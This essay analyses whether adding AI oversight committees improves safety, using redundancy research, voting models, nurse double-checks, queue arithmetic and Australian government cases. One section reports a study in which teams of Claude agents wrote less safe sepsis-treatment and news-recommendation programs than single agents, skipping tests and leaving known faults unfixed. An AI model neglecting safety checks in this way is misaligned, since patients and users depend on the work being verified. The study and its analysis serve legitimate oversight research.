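After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make them less secure. Long extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* describe three ways that redundancy can reduce safety. An extra part may create a fault that disables all the others, as when an aircraft engine explodes. People may do less because they expect others to do the work. And those in charge may take bigger risks because they trust the backup.

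Sagan's example of misplaced trust is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. On the night before the launch, engineers worried that the cold would affect the first ring. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but they changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second ring. The cold affected both rings. Other accounts blame pressure to launch or a gradual acceptance of abnormal results, which may also have contributed. Still, a project team could similarly launch a doubtful AI model because it expects an ethics panel to review it, even if the panel has never met, as was the case at the Australian tax office.

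Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows that the number of guards that is too many depends heavily on how each extra guard is assumed to affect everyone's effectiveness. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75 per cent effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. With these numbers, the detection formula gives the following results.

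| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, a third guard makes the site slightly less secure and a sixth leaves it defenceless. In the multiplying versions, a third guard clearly helps. Bunn finds these more plausible because many sites around the world employ large numbers of guards, and the people who run them evidently don't think effectiveness falls to zero with six.

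Bunn adds that having more people can make them try harder. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of stopping, and they might stay and fight if there were more of them. Similarly, an ethics officer may give in to a popular project when alone but hold out with an ally.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms using a simulation, but the results of a simulation depend on its assumptions. Bunn noted that there were no public data on how strong the effects are, and proposed collecting some from mock attacks. An organisation that tests its AI reviewers with planted faults could also vary the number of other people it says are checking.

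Anecdotes don't settle the question either. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 reviewers had missed this. Norman suspects that each reviewer was less thorough because there were so many. But the reviewers may equally well have shared a blind spot, in which case ten diligent ones would have missed the mistake too.

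### One reviewer with influence, or three without

Detection only helps if somebody acts on it. If a is the probability that someone acts on a fault once a reviewer has found it, the chance of action is

action = a × (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

Suppose three advisory panels review a model that contains an error. There is a 30 per cent chance that the error is one all reviewers would miss. If it isn't, each panel has a 60 per cent chance of catching it independently. If managers act on half of what the panels find, the chance that they act on the error is 32.8 per cent. With a single reviewer whose findings managers act on 90 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 37.8 per cent. For Ontario's medical reviewers of AI scribes, the weakest factor was the chance that managers would act on their findings.

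### Three chances to stop a sound project

Reviewers also object to AI projects that have nothing seriously wrong with them. If three bodies must all approve a project, and each independently rejects 10 per cent of sound ones, together they will block 27.1 per cent of sound projects (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271).

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) study this trade-off between rejecting good projects and approving bad ones. In their committee, every member judges every project, and a project goes ahead if enough members approve it. In a hierarchy, a project moves up only when the level below has approved it. Queensland's photographs are handled this way, reaching the revenue office only after the vendor's staff have passed them. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee that requires unanimity, but it needs fewer reviews because the upper levels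 don't review projects that a lower level has rejected. In what they call a polyarchy, a project needs only one person's approval to go ahead.

The table applies these rules to three reviewers who each reject 60 per cent of faulty systems and 10 per cent of sound ones.

| Rule | Faulty systems stopped | Sound systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 93.6% | 27.1% |
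| Two of three must approve | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| One approval is enough | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Suppose an agency proposes 100 systems and ten are faulty. Requiring three reviewers to approve each system instead of two stops about three more faulty systems and 22 more sound ones. The third approval is worth requiring only if launching a faulty system does at least 7.6 times as much damage as stopping a sound one. A chatbot that drafts letters probably doesn't meet that threshold, but a model that can hold back thousands of people's housing money might.

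Sah and Stiglitz prove a general version of this. If reviewers are as likely to pass a bad project as to reject a good one, and the average project breaks even, a simple majority is the best rule. The committee should require more than a majority when the projects are worse and its members are more likely to pass a bad project than to reject a good one. When a committee grows, the number of approvals it requires should also grow, but by less than the number of new members. An agency that adds three seats to a board and still requires unanimous approval therefore makes the board stricter, perhaps unintentionally.

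In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions that favour polyarchies, in which any one reviewer can approve a project, were the more plausible ones. But they were considering economic projects, and the case for letting one reviewer approve a project is much weaker when a bad one can injure people outside the organisation.

### Majority votes and the reasons to read the file

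The figure of 64.8 per cent for a two-thirds vote is an example of a result from 1785. The French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time in a group of three, about 75 per cent in a group of 11, and about 98 per cent in a group of 101.

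When voters are more often wrong than right, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each reviewer spots a subtle fault only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three spots it 35 per cent of the time and a majority of 11 about 25 per cent. This matters for AI because the worst faults may be visible only to the one member who understands the statistics. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, members pass on only a yes or a no, so that member is outvoted. A real committee can let the statistician explain. The explanation makes the others' votes less independent, but that matters little when the statistician has found a real fault.

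Condorcet took each voter's knowledge as given. In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (2004), the economist Nicola Persico asked why members would bother to acquire it. A member's vote changes the result only when the others are evenly split. If the others are each right 60 per cent of the time, this happens 48 per cent of the time in a committee of three and 20 per cent in a committee of 11. If reading a long technical file made one member 10 percentage points more accurate, it would make the committee of three 4.8 points more accurate and the committee of 11 only 2 points more accurate.

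If a file takes a weekend to read, members of a larger committee may well not read it. The best committee is therefore smaller than Condorcet's theorem suggests, because a small committee that has read the file can do better than a large one that hasn't. Persico also found that requiring near-unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. Under unanimity, a member's vote matters only when everyone else votes for the change, which seldom happens if their information is poor.

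The chair can solve part of the problem by giving each member a question that nobody else will answer, such as whether error rates differ between groups of claimants. The member then can't rely on the others to check it.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. This is simpler than reviewing an AI system, and the right answer is on the prescription, so a second check ought to work well.

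*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older comparison in which the error rate was 29 per cent lower with two nurses checking than with one, at 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines instead of 2.98. If the second nurse had independently caught 60 per cent of the errors the first missed, the rate would have fallen to about 1.2. The original researchers doubted that a difference of less than one error per 1,000 medicines mattered clinically, although it could add up to many errors in a large hospital.

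*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked double-checking to a similar reduction (30 per cent) in the risk of a missed dose. But it compared prescriptions that staff had double-checked with ones they hadn't, and staff who find time for a second check may be less rushed in general.

An Australian hospital let one nurse check medicines that had previously needed two. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, according to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*. With so few errors, the study could have missed a large effect. It also relied on incident reports, which leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

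The systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it compared didn't define an independent double-check or measure whether nurses did one, so they don't show whether a proper second check works. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* therefore overstates the finding when it cites the review as showing that double-checking is "not an effective intervention".

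Many second checks probably aren't done properly. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains that they range from an independent check to one nurse confirming what the other has just said, and the record may look the same either way. Nurses are often interrupted, can't find a colleague or think the check is unnecessary. In a simulation with opioids, *Opioid Room of Horrors* found that the median participant did one of the seven steps in a double-check. The most common step was checking the dose, which just under half did.

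An AI committee could sign a form after just as little checking. A hospital could make the second check more independent by having the second nurse calculate the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer. Similarly, reviewers of a model could write down what they think its main risks are before they see anyone else's view.

### A safety lead among nine AI agents

AI developers now often split a job among several AI agents, and researchers can run the same job many times with different team arrangements. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 tasks to show that agents that behave ethically on their own may behave less ethically in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why.

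In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95 per cent target meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

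Srinivasan and colleagues had either one agent write the whole program or a project manager agent divide it among eight programmer agents, with all nine running on the same model. They repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. A second task was to write a program that recommends news articles, where the popular articles were mostly misinformation.

The table shows how much better each arrangement did than the basic team, after adjusting for differences between the models. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

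| Arrangement | Sepsis, gain in points | News, gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight existing programmers, so the improvement on the sepsis task didn't require a bigger team. The lead was responsible for the finished program's safety and had the authority to change any file, including other programmers' work. On the news task, however, having a lead without the document achieved almost nothing, which is a reason for caution. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable arrangement across both tasks.

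Adding reviews was less successful. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having separate reviewers, other programmers or the manager review each part of the program, which wasn't finished until its reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap with the single agent, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety didn't work either.

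To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program on real data, less often noticed that it was missing patients, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between the team and the single agent on the sepsis task, but only 16 per cent on the news task, which was not statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so there is good evidence that the arrangements caused the gains in the table. The evidence for the explanation is weaker, because the researchers only observed how often agents tested and fixed things and did not vary it themselves.

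The scores also don't measure errors in the ordinary sense. A program that treated everybody would catch every case of sepsis but fail completely on cost. The study treats the single agent's compromise as correct, but a hospital manager might disagree.

### Would people behave the same way?

The resemblance between groups of AI agents and human groups is striking, but may be partly superficial. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) argues that the agents may act like human teams because developers designed them with human teams in mind. The causes of their behavior may still differ. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, so an agent that ignores a fault in somebody else's file may only be keeping to its task, whereas an official who does the same may be overworked or afraid of annoying a colleague.

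The agents were also copies of one another, with the same knowledge and presumably many of the same blind spots. A committee with a lawyer, a nurse and a statistician should share fewer. The programmers in the basic team couldn't exchange messages, while committee members can talk to each other. And the agents were building a program in parts, which is closer to the work of a project team than to several boards reading one finished file.

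A human safety lead would face pressures that the AI lead didn't, such as a director who has a deadline and helps decide the lead's next promotion. These pressures could make the role much less effective among people. The role could also work better, because a person whose name is on the decision has a reputation to lose.

Even among Claude models, the effect of naming a safety lead varied widely. On the sepsis task, it raised the score by 79 points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, and made practically no difference with the older Opus 4.1. On the news task, it lowered Opus 4.1's score by almost six points. An agency that wants to know whether a safety lead would help its own committee will therefore have to try it with people.

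## When does another body cost more than it adds?

The AI teams gained a safety lead without adding a member, because one of the existing programmers took on the role. A new committee needs people to sit on it and write its papers, and projects have to wait for its decisions. A new body can also make it unclear who is responsible for what, so that an important task goes undone.

### The hours

If a committee's 12 members each spend four hours a month on its work, they spend 576 hours a year (12 × 4 × 12), about a third of a full-time job. That excludes the time of the staff who arrange the meetings and the project teams who prepare the files. If the committee reviews eight systems a month and each team spends 15 hours on its file, the teams spend 1,440 hours a year, two and a half times as much as the members.

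Whether the committee is worth the 576 hours its members spend on it each year depends on what it achieves. In the invented benefits department, the model's fault delays payments to 380 seasonal workers with correct claims every month. If the committee got the model fixed one month sooner, its members would have spent about an hour and a half for each person spared a late payment, which seems worthwhile. If they read the monthly report all year and never noticed the fault, the department would have done better to spend those hours re-examining 1,152 claims.

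Published figures for the cost of AI oversight bodies are hard to find. IRS officials told GAO that AI spending in general is difficult to track because some costs, such as shared computing platforms, don't belong to any one use case. The IRS also pays for administrative work such as governance. It estimated that the two units most involved with AI spent over $58 million on AI in the 2024 financial year, but that total covers far more than oversight and leaves out some staff costs.

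Better records exist for US federal advisory committees, which bring in outside experts. There are about 1,000 of them, with around 70,000 members, and agencies must report what they cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act*. But when the Government Accountability Office checked 11 committees' figures for 2017 and 2018, about 29 per cent of the cost entries didn't match the agencies' own records. An agency's internal AI governance board, made up of its own officials, wouldn't appear in these records.

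Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on technology, advertised for an executive to set up and run the new AI Review Committee. The job also includes briefing ministers and advising on AI policy, according to iTnews' *DTA seeks federal AI oversight committee lead*, so only part of the salary is a cost of the committee.

Poole (2026), a deputy chief executive of the DTA, told the chairs of government audit committees in July that agencies often estimate an AI system's cost at the pilot stage and never properly again. The business case may cover the licence and initial training but omit monitoring, maintenance and retirement. If an agency hasn't budgeted for monitoring, its new committee may have no monitoring reports to review.

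### Why a nearly full committee is slow

Suppose an oversight body can review ten cases a month. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time between a case's arrival and the decision is

average time in review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both rates are in cases per month. The table also shows what happens when each case must pass through three such bodies in turn.

| Cases arriving each month | Average time at one body | Average time at three in sequence | Average number of cases at each body |
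|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 months | 0.6 months | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 4 |
| 9 | 1 month | 3 months | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 6 months | 19 |

The body can handle all of these workloads, but the time in review quadruples when arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 cases a month. Cases come in bunches, and some take much longer than others, so backlogs sometimes form. A body with room for two extra cases a month clears a backlog much faster than one with room for half a case. At 9.5 arrivals a month, the average case waits 1.9 months for a review that takes a tenth of a month, or about three days.

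The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that the body takes one case at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a case and that the body has worked at the same pace long enough for the average to settle. For three bodies in sequence, every case must go through all three, and the time each body takes on a case must be unrelated to the time the others took.

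The results depend heavily on these assumptions. If every review took equally long, the average time at 9.5 arrivals a month would fall from two months to about one. Three bodies in sequence would take about 1.25 months, because the first would release cases at a steady pace that the others could match. Real reviews fall between these extremes. If arrivals exceed capacity, there is no stable average, because the backlog grows until the body hires more people, works faster or turns cases away.

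Most committees also take cases in batches, on fixed dates, and want the papers beforehand. DTA's *Secretaries Digital and Data Committee Terms of Reference*, which govern a committee of Australian department heads, call for papers about five business days before each meeting. If a committee with that rule met monthly, a case arriving on a random day would wait about three weeks on average for a decision, even with no backlog.

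Delays from review can lose an organisation more staff time than the committee's meetings take. Suppose each system under review would save 20 staff hours a month once launched, and that the hours lost to waiting cannot be recovered. With eight new systems a month and an average review time of half a month, the organisation loses 960 hours a year. With 9.5 new systems a month and an average review time of two months, it loses 4,560 hours, about eight times what the 12 members spend on the committee. Some of that loss is worth accepting, because a faulty system does no harm while it is under review.

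Delay can also reduce oversight. Poole says staff under pressure turn to consumer AI tools when the official ones are too slow, too limited or unavailable. If an official chatbot has been in review for six months and an employee pastes a case file into a public one instead, none of the three committees oversees that use.

### Duplicated work and work that nobody does

People who complain about too many committees may mean different things. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a guide for auditors and policymakers, defines the three terms in its title. The last row of this table describes a gap, which is the opposite problem.

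| Term | Meaning | Example in the benefits department |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Several organisations work in the same broad area, and the service could be better | A privacy office, a security team and an ethics panel each review part of the model |
| Overlap | Organisations have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries | The ethics panel and a data committee both consider fairness |
| Duplication | Organisations do the same work for the same people | Both run the same fairness test on the same model |
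| Gap | Every body assumes that another is doing a task | Nobody tests the model again after the supplier updates it |

Under GAO's definitions, none of its three conditions is necessarily bad. Auditors using the guide next look for good and bad effects on how programmes run, what they achieve and what they cost. When GAO did this for 18 federal food programmes, it found that having several programmes helped households, because no single one was meant to meet all their needs, but that officials also spent time separately administering similar benefits for similar people.

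GAO's study of consumer product safety, described in the same guide, found both useful overlap and a possible gap among the eight federal agencies that shared oversight in 2014. The road safety agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission both regulated certain infant carriers that parents also use in cars, and agencies reported that combining their expertise made oversight more comprehensive. But it was unclear whether the commission or the Coast Guard should regulate some recreational boating equipment. The two worked together infrequently and informally, and GAO warned that some potentially unsafe products might go unregulated.

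Gaps are harder to notice than duplication, because a project team will complain about filling in two similar forms but not about an assessment that nobody has asked for. Queensland's transport department had three kinds of committee for its cameras but no full ethical risk assessment of the cameras. A central record of its AI systems might have shown the omission, but the department didn't keep one.

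In hospitals, oversight of AI may weaken after launch. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that committees to assess new AI now exist almost everywhere, but that it is much less clear who checks the same tool 18 months later. A committee may never review AI that a supplier switches on inside existing business software. The article is a trade publication's account of a discussion among technology managers, so it is better evidence of their concerns than of how common the problem is.

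A recent Australian case is harder to classify. After an incident involving OpenAI affected Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, the prime minister's department reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that officials hadn't considered the wider policy and regulatory implications early enough across government. The procedures suited malicious attacks, and officials were unsure whether this incident was something new.

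The review called for technical agencies and the national cyber security coordinator to share information better. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Each agency may have thought that another was looking at the wider questions, or none may have realised that the questions existed. A clearer division of duties would help much more in the first case than in the second.

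### From three links to 28

Every new body may have to coordinate with all the existing ones. With n bodies, each can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible links is

links = n(n − 1) / 2

Three bodies have three possible links between them, five have ten and eight have 28. Adding a ninth, which would match the number of bodies at the Australian tax office, creates eight more links.

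The eight product safety agencies therefore had 28 possible links, and the one between the Coast Guard and the commission was weak. But the formula doesn't measure how many links the agencies need. The agency that regulates nuclear materials may have little to discuss with the one that regulates boats. If one body coordinates the other seven, seven links may be enough.

The US departments of Labor, Education, and Health and Human Services did something similar to carry out a 2014 law on job training. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) describes how senior appointees from the three departments oversaw a coordinating committee that connected them with nine working groups. Counting the appointees and the committee, there were 11 groups with 55 possible links between them, but only ten links are necessary if every group reports through the committee. However, a problem that concerns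 two working groups may then have to go through the committee, so a busy committee can delay all nine.

### Putting one body or person in charge

The usual remedy for unclear responsibility is to choose a leader. GAO advises that a single leader centralises accountability and speeds up decisions, while shared leadership can win more support from the agencies involved.

This advice is sensible, but it rests mostly on experience. GAO reviewed academic studies, interviewed nine specialists and six award-winning senior officials, and drew examples from 58 of its own reports. GAO's earlier study, *Managing for Results*, examined four interagency groups that GAO had selected because they already followed its recommended practices. The study didn't compare them with similar groups that didn't follow the practices, so it can't show how much the practices helped.

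The queue model gives another reason to combine bodies. Suppose three bodies in sequence each receive 9.5 cases a month and can handle ten. If they merge into one team that does all three reviews of each case, and every member can help with every review, the average time to complete a case's reviews falls from six months to two with the same staff. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a privacy lawyer can't do the statistician's work when the statistician falls behind.

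Naming an accountable official doesn't always put one person in charge. ANU Cybernetics' *Digital Transformation Agency* reports that the DTA itself has two accountable officials under the government's AI policy. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* lists an accountable official, a separate chief AI officer and an AI governance committee chaired by the department's chief operating officer.

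At Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, the role passed from the chief information officer to the chief operating officer and back within three months, according to APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal*. The tracker uses an AI model to summarise changes in agencies' published statements, so the details may be inaccurate. These arrangements may work well, but staff with an urgent problem need to know which of these people can stop a system.

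### Writing down who decides

Writing down who can make which decisions takes little effort and can remove much of this confusion. For each kind of AI system, a single page could list who approves it, whom they must consult, who can suspend it and who checks that faults are fixed. GAO recommends that groups agree on how they will make decisions and, where appropriate, put their agreements in writing.

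The page also needs definitions. GAO reviewed research on cleaning up nuclear waste at 16 sites and found that the sites interpreted "research and development" differently, so the Department of Energy couldn't be sure it was collecting consistent information. Two AI committees with different definitions of "high-risk" could each conclude that the other was responsible for a system.

It should also be clear that completing a form is different from getting approval. DTA's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) warns agencies not to treat the tool as authorising a proposed use of AI. Somebody still has to read the completed assessment and decide whether to approve the use.

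The best time to settle these questions is before a new body exists. In 2019 the US State Department told Congress it planned a new bureau for cyberspace security. Officials from six agencies that worked with the department on the subject later told GAO they hadn't known about the plan. GAO thought this raised the risk of overlap and duplication. The department consulted other agencies before opening a successor bureau in 2022, but GAO's account doesn't show whether the consultation made the bureau work better.

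### Lighter review for low-risk systems

Some Queensland agencies told the Queensland Audit Office that the state's ethical risk assessment may be too complex for low-risk AI. They wanted a more flexible version, which they thought would be more efficient and still effective. The auditors noted that other Australian governments use a short threshold test to decide how much assessment a system needs. They recommended guidance on alternatives for lower-risk systems, and the department responsible agreed.

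People who fill in a form usually prefer a shorter one, so the agencies' complaint doesn't prove that this form wastes time. The auditors didn't measure how long it took or compare its results with those of a simpler test. But under the queue model, exempting even a few cases could greatly reduce delays. If a body receives 9.5 cases a month and sends 1.5 of them (16 per cent) to a quick check, the average time for the rest falls by 75 per cent, from two months to half a month.

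Queensland also reduces repetition by assessing some widely used tools centrally, including Microsoft's Copilot. Each agency still has to consider its own use of the tool, because using Copilot to summarise a child protection file presents different risks from using it to summarise a public report.

How well lighter review works depends on how accurately staff rate each system's risk. Suppose 20 of an agency's 100 systems have a serious fault. A full review catches 60 per cent of these faults, and a quick check catches 20 per cent. If staff send exactly those 20 systems to full review, the agency catches 12 faults. If they mistakenly rate five of the 20 as low-risk and give those only a quick check, it catches ten.

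A full review of all 100 would also catch 12, but only if the reviewers were as careful with 100 files as with 20. If the extra work cut their success rate from 60 to 50 per cent, they would catch ten, no more than the lighter system would catch if staff misrated a quarter of the faulty systems. The choice therefore depends on how often staff misrate systems and how much a heavy workload weakens the reviews, and an agency could measure both.

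Project teams have a reason to choose the lower rating, as the Dutch auditors pointed out. One protection is to fully review a random sample of low-rated systems. In this example, 85 systems have a low rating and five of them shouldn't. A random sample of ten has about a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. Knowing that someone may check could also make teams rate their systems more honestly.

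### Deadlines and closures

A deadline doesn't give reviewers any more time. In the queue model, a body that receives 8 cases a month and can review 10 would miss a one-month deadline in about 14 per cent of cases. If it received 9.5 a month, it would miss the deadline in about 61 per cent. Reviewers could meet the deadline by reading less carefully, which would improve the figures for oversight activity but make the oversight itself less effective.

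What happens when a review deadline passes matters as much as how long the deadline is. If the system goes ahead automatically, a team with a doubtful project has a reason to submit a long file and wait, but if it is refused automatically, a committee can stop projects by doing nothing. Passing the case to an accountable official, with a note of what remains unchecked, avoids both problems, provided the official doesn't approve every case that arrives this way. In GAO's job training example, the coordinating committee set and monitored timelines, though GAO's description doesn't show whether the timelines sped up the work.

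Closing old bodies frees time for new ones. GAO has found that collaborative groups may need to stop once they have achieved their goal, or if they can't agree on one. The General Services Administration reviews each US advisory committee every year and considers whether to end it, yet the number of committees has stayed near 1,000. The reviews may be too lenient, or new committees may be replacing the ones that close.

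A body that makes no decisions may still be useful. Axon's ethics board had no decision rights, but it told the public about a plan it had voted against. Before closing a body, an organisation should ask what changed because of it in the past year and who will take over its duties. The Australian tax office dissolved its data committee in 2022 and founded a similar one 21 months later.

### Australia's new committee

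Australia's cross-service AI Review Committee combines several of these remedies. It reviews only a minority of systems, and agencies stay accountable for every system. The committee had held its first meeting by mid-July 2026.

DTA (2026) lists six members of the AI Review Committee, including the privacy commissioner, the national cyber security coordinator and a manager from the government's AI Safety Institute, with the DTA's chief executive as chair. Few agencies could assemble that much expertise themselves. The committee can consider systems that remain high-risk after an agency has applied its safeguards, as well as new uses that an agency finds highly sensitive, complex or novel. It can also draw lessons for other agencies from serious incidents, according to DTA's *About the AI Review Committee*.

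The committee's advice isn't binding, which limits the damage if the committee is slow or wrong, because an agency can go ahead anyway. In practice, an official may hesitate to launch a high-risk system against the privacy commissioner's advice, since that would be hard to defend if something went wrong. But that pressure is much weaker if the public doesn't know what the committee advised. The DTA has promised to publish a communiqué after meetings, and its usefulness will depend partly on whether it mentions advice that agencies rejected.

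The way cases reach the committee is a bigger weakness. Agencies judge the risk that remains after their own safeguards, so an agency that overestimates its safeguards will rate its risk too low and may never ask for advice. The committee could therefore mostly see proposals from cautious agencies. It also considers new uses before launch, so models already in use, as the tax office's 43 were, would probably come to its attention only after a serious incident.

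The committee's members all work for the federal government, as iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* had reported they would. They are independent of most agencies that seek advice, and the privacy commissioner, as a regulator, has reason to be critical. But Andrew Watson, the tax office's chief data officer, would have a conflict of interest if the tax office brought a case.

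Poole wants agencies to ask for advice early enough to change a system's design. She also warned audit committees that managers who find a committee obstructive may bring matters to it later, describe them more narrowly or bypass it. An early conversation probably wastes less work than a late refusal, though a committee that has helped to design a system may find the system harder to criticise.

### What simplification can lose

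An organisation that replaces its committees with one official may lose expertise. GAO notes that often no single person or organisation has the authority, resources and skills to solve a problem that crosses several fields. The official can ask specialists for advice, but must know enough to tell which ones to ask.

Independence is harder to get from existing officials. At Australia's Department of Home Affairs, the chief data officer is also the chief AI officer, whose duties include promoting AI adoption, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*. Like Watson at the tax office, this official has less reason than an outsider to look for faults.

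Merging two bodies can also remove a useful second review if they had different information. It may not reduce the work much either. If the merged committee still has to answer the same questions about privacy, security and fairness, merging mainly cuts meetings and repeated requests to project teams. A department should probably merge committees that often duplicate each other's work, but if nobody is doing a necessary task, it needs to assign that task to someone.

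### A test for a proposed body

Before creating another oversight body, an organisation can ask what new information, power or independence the body would bring, and what it would delay. The table applies these questions to two proposals for the invented benefits department and to Australia's committee.

| Body | New information | New power | Independence | What it delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second ethics panel that reads the monthly report | None | None | Some, if the members are outsiders | Every new model, by about three weeks if it meets monthly |
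| A small team that examines individual claims and can suspend the model | Error rates for each type of claimant | Can stop the model | Strong, if it doesn't report to the director of claims | Little, because it works while the model is running |
| Australia's AI Review Committee | Specialist knowledge, applied to the agency's own account | None | From most agencies, but not from the government | New uses that agencies refer to it |

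The second ethics panel would add little except another opinion on the same report. The case for the small team is much stronger, but the department should first ask whether its existing committee could get the claims data and the power to suspend the model. That would bring most of the benefit without a new body, although the committee would lack the team's independence if the director of claims chairs it. If the department does create the team, it should set a date, perhaps a year later, to close it unless the team can show that it found a fault that somebody corrected, or that it tested thoroughly enough to establish that there was probably little to find.
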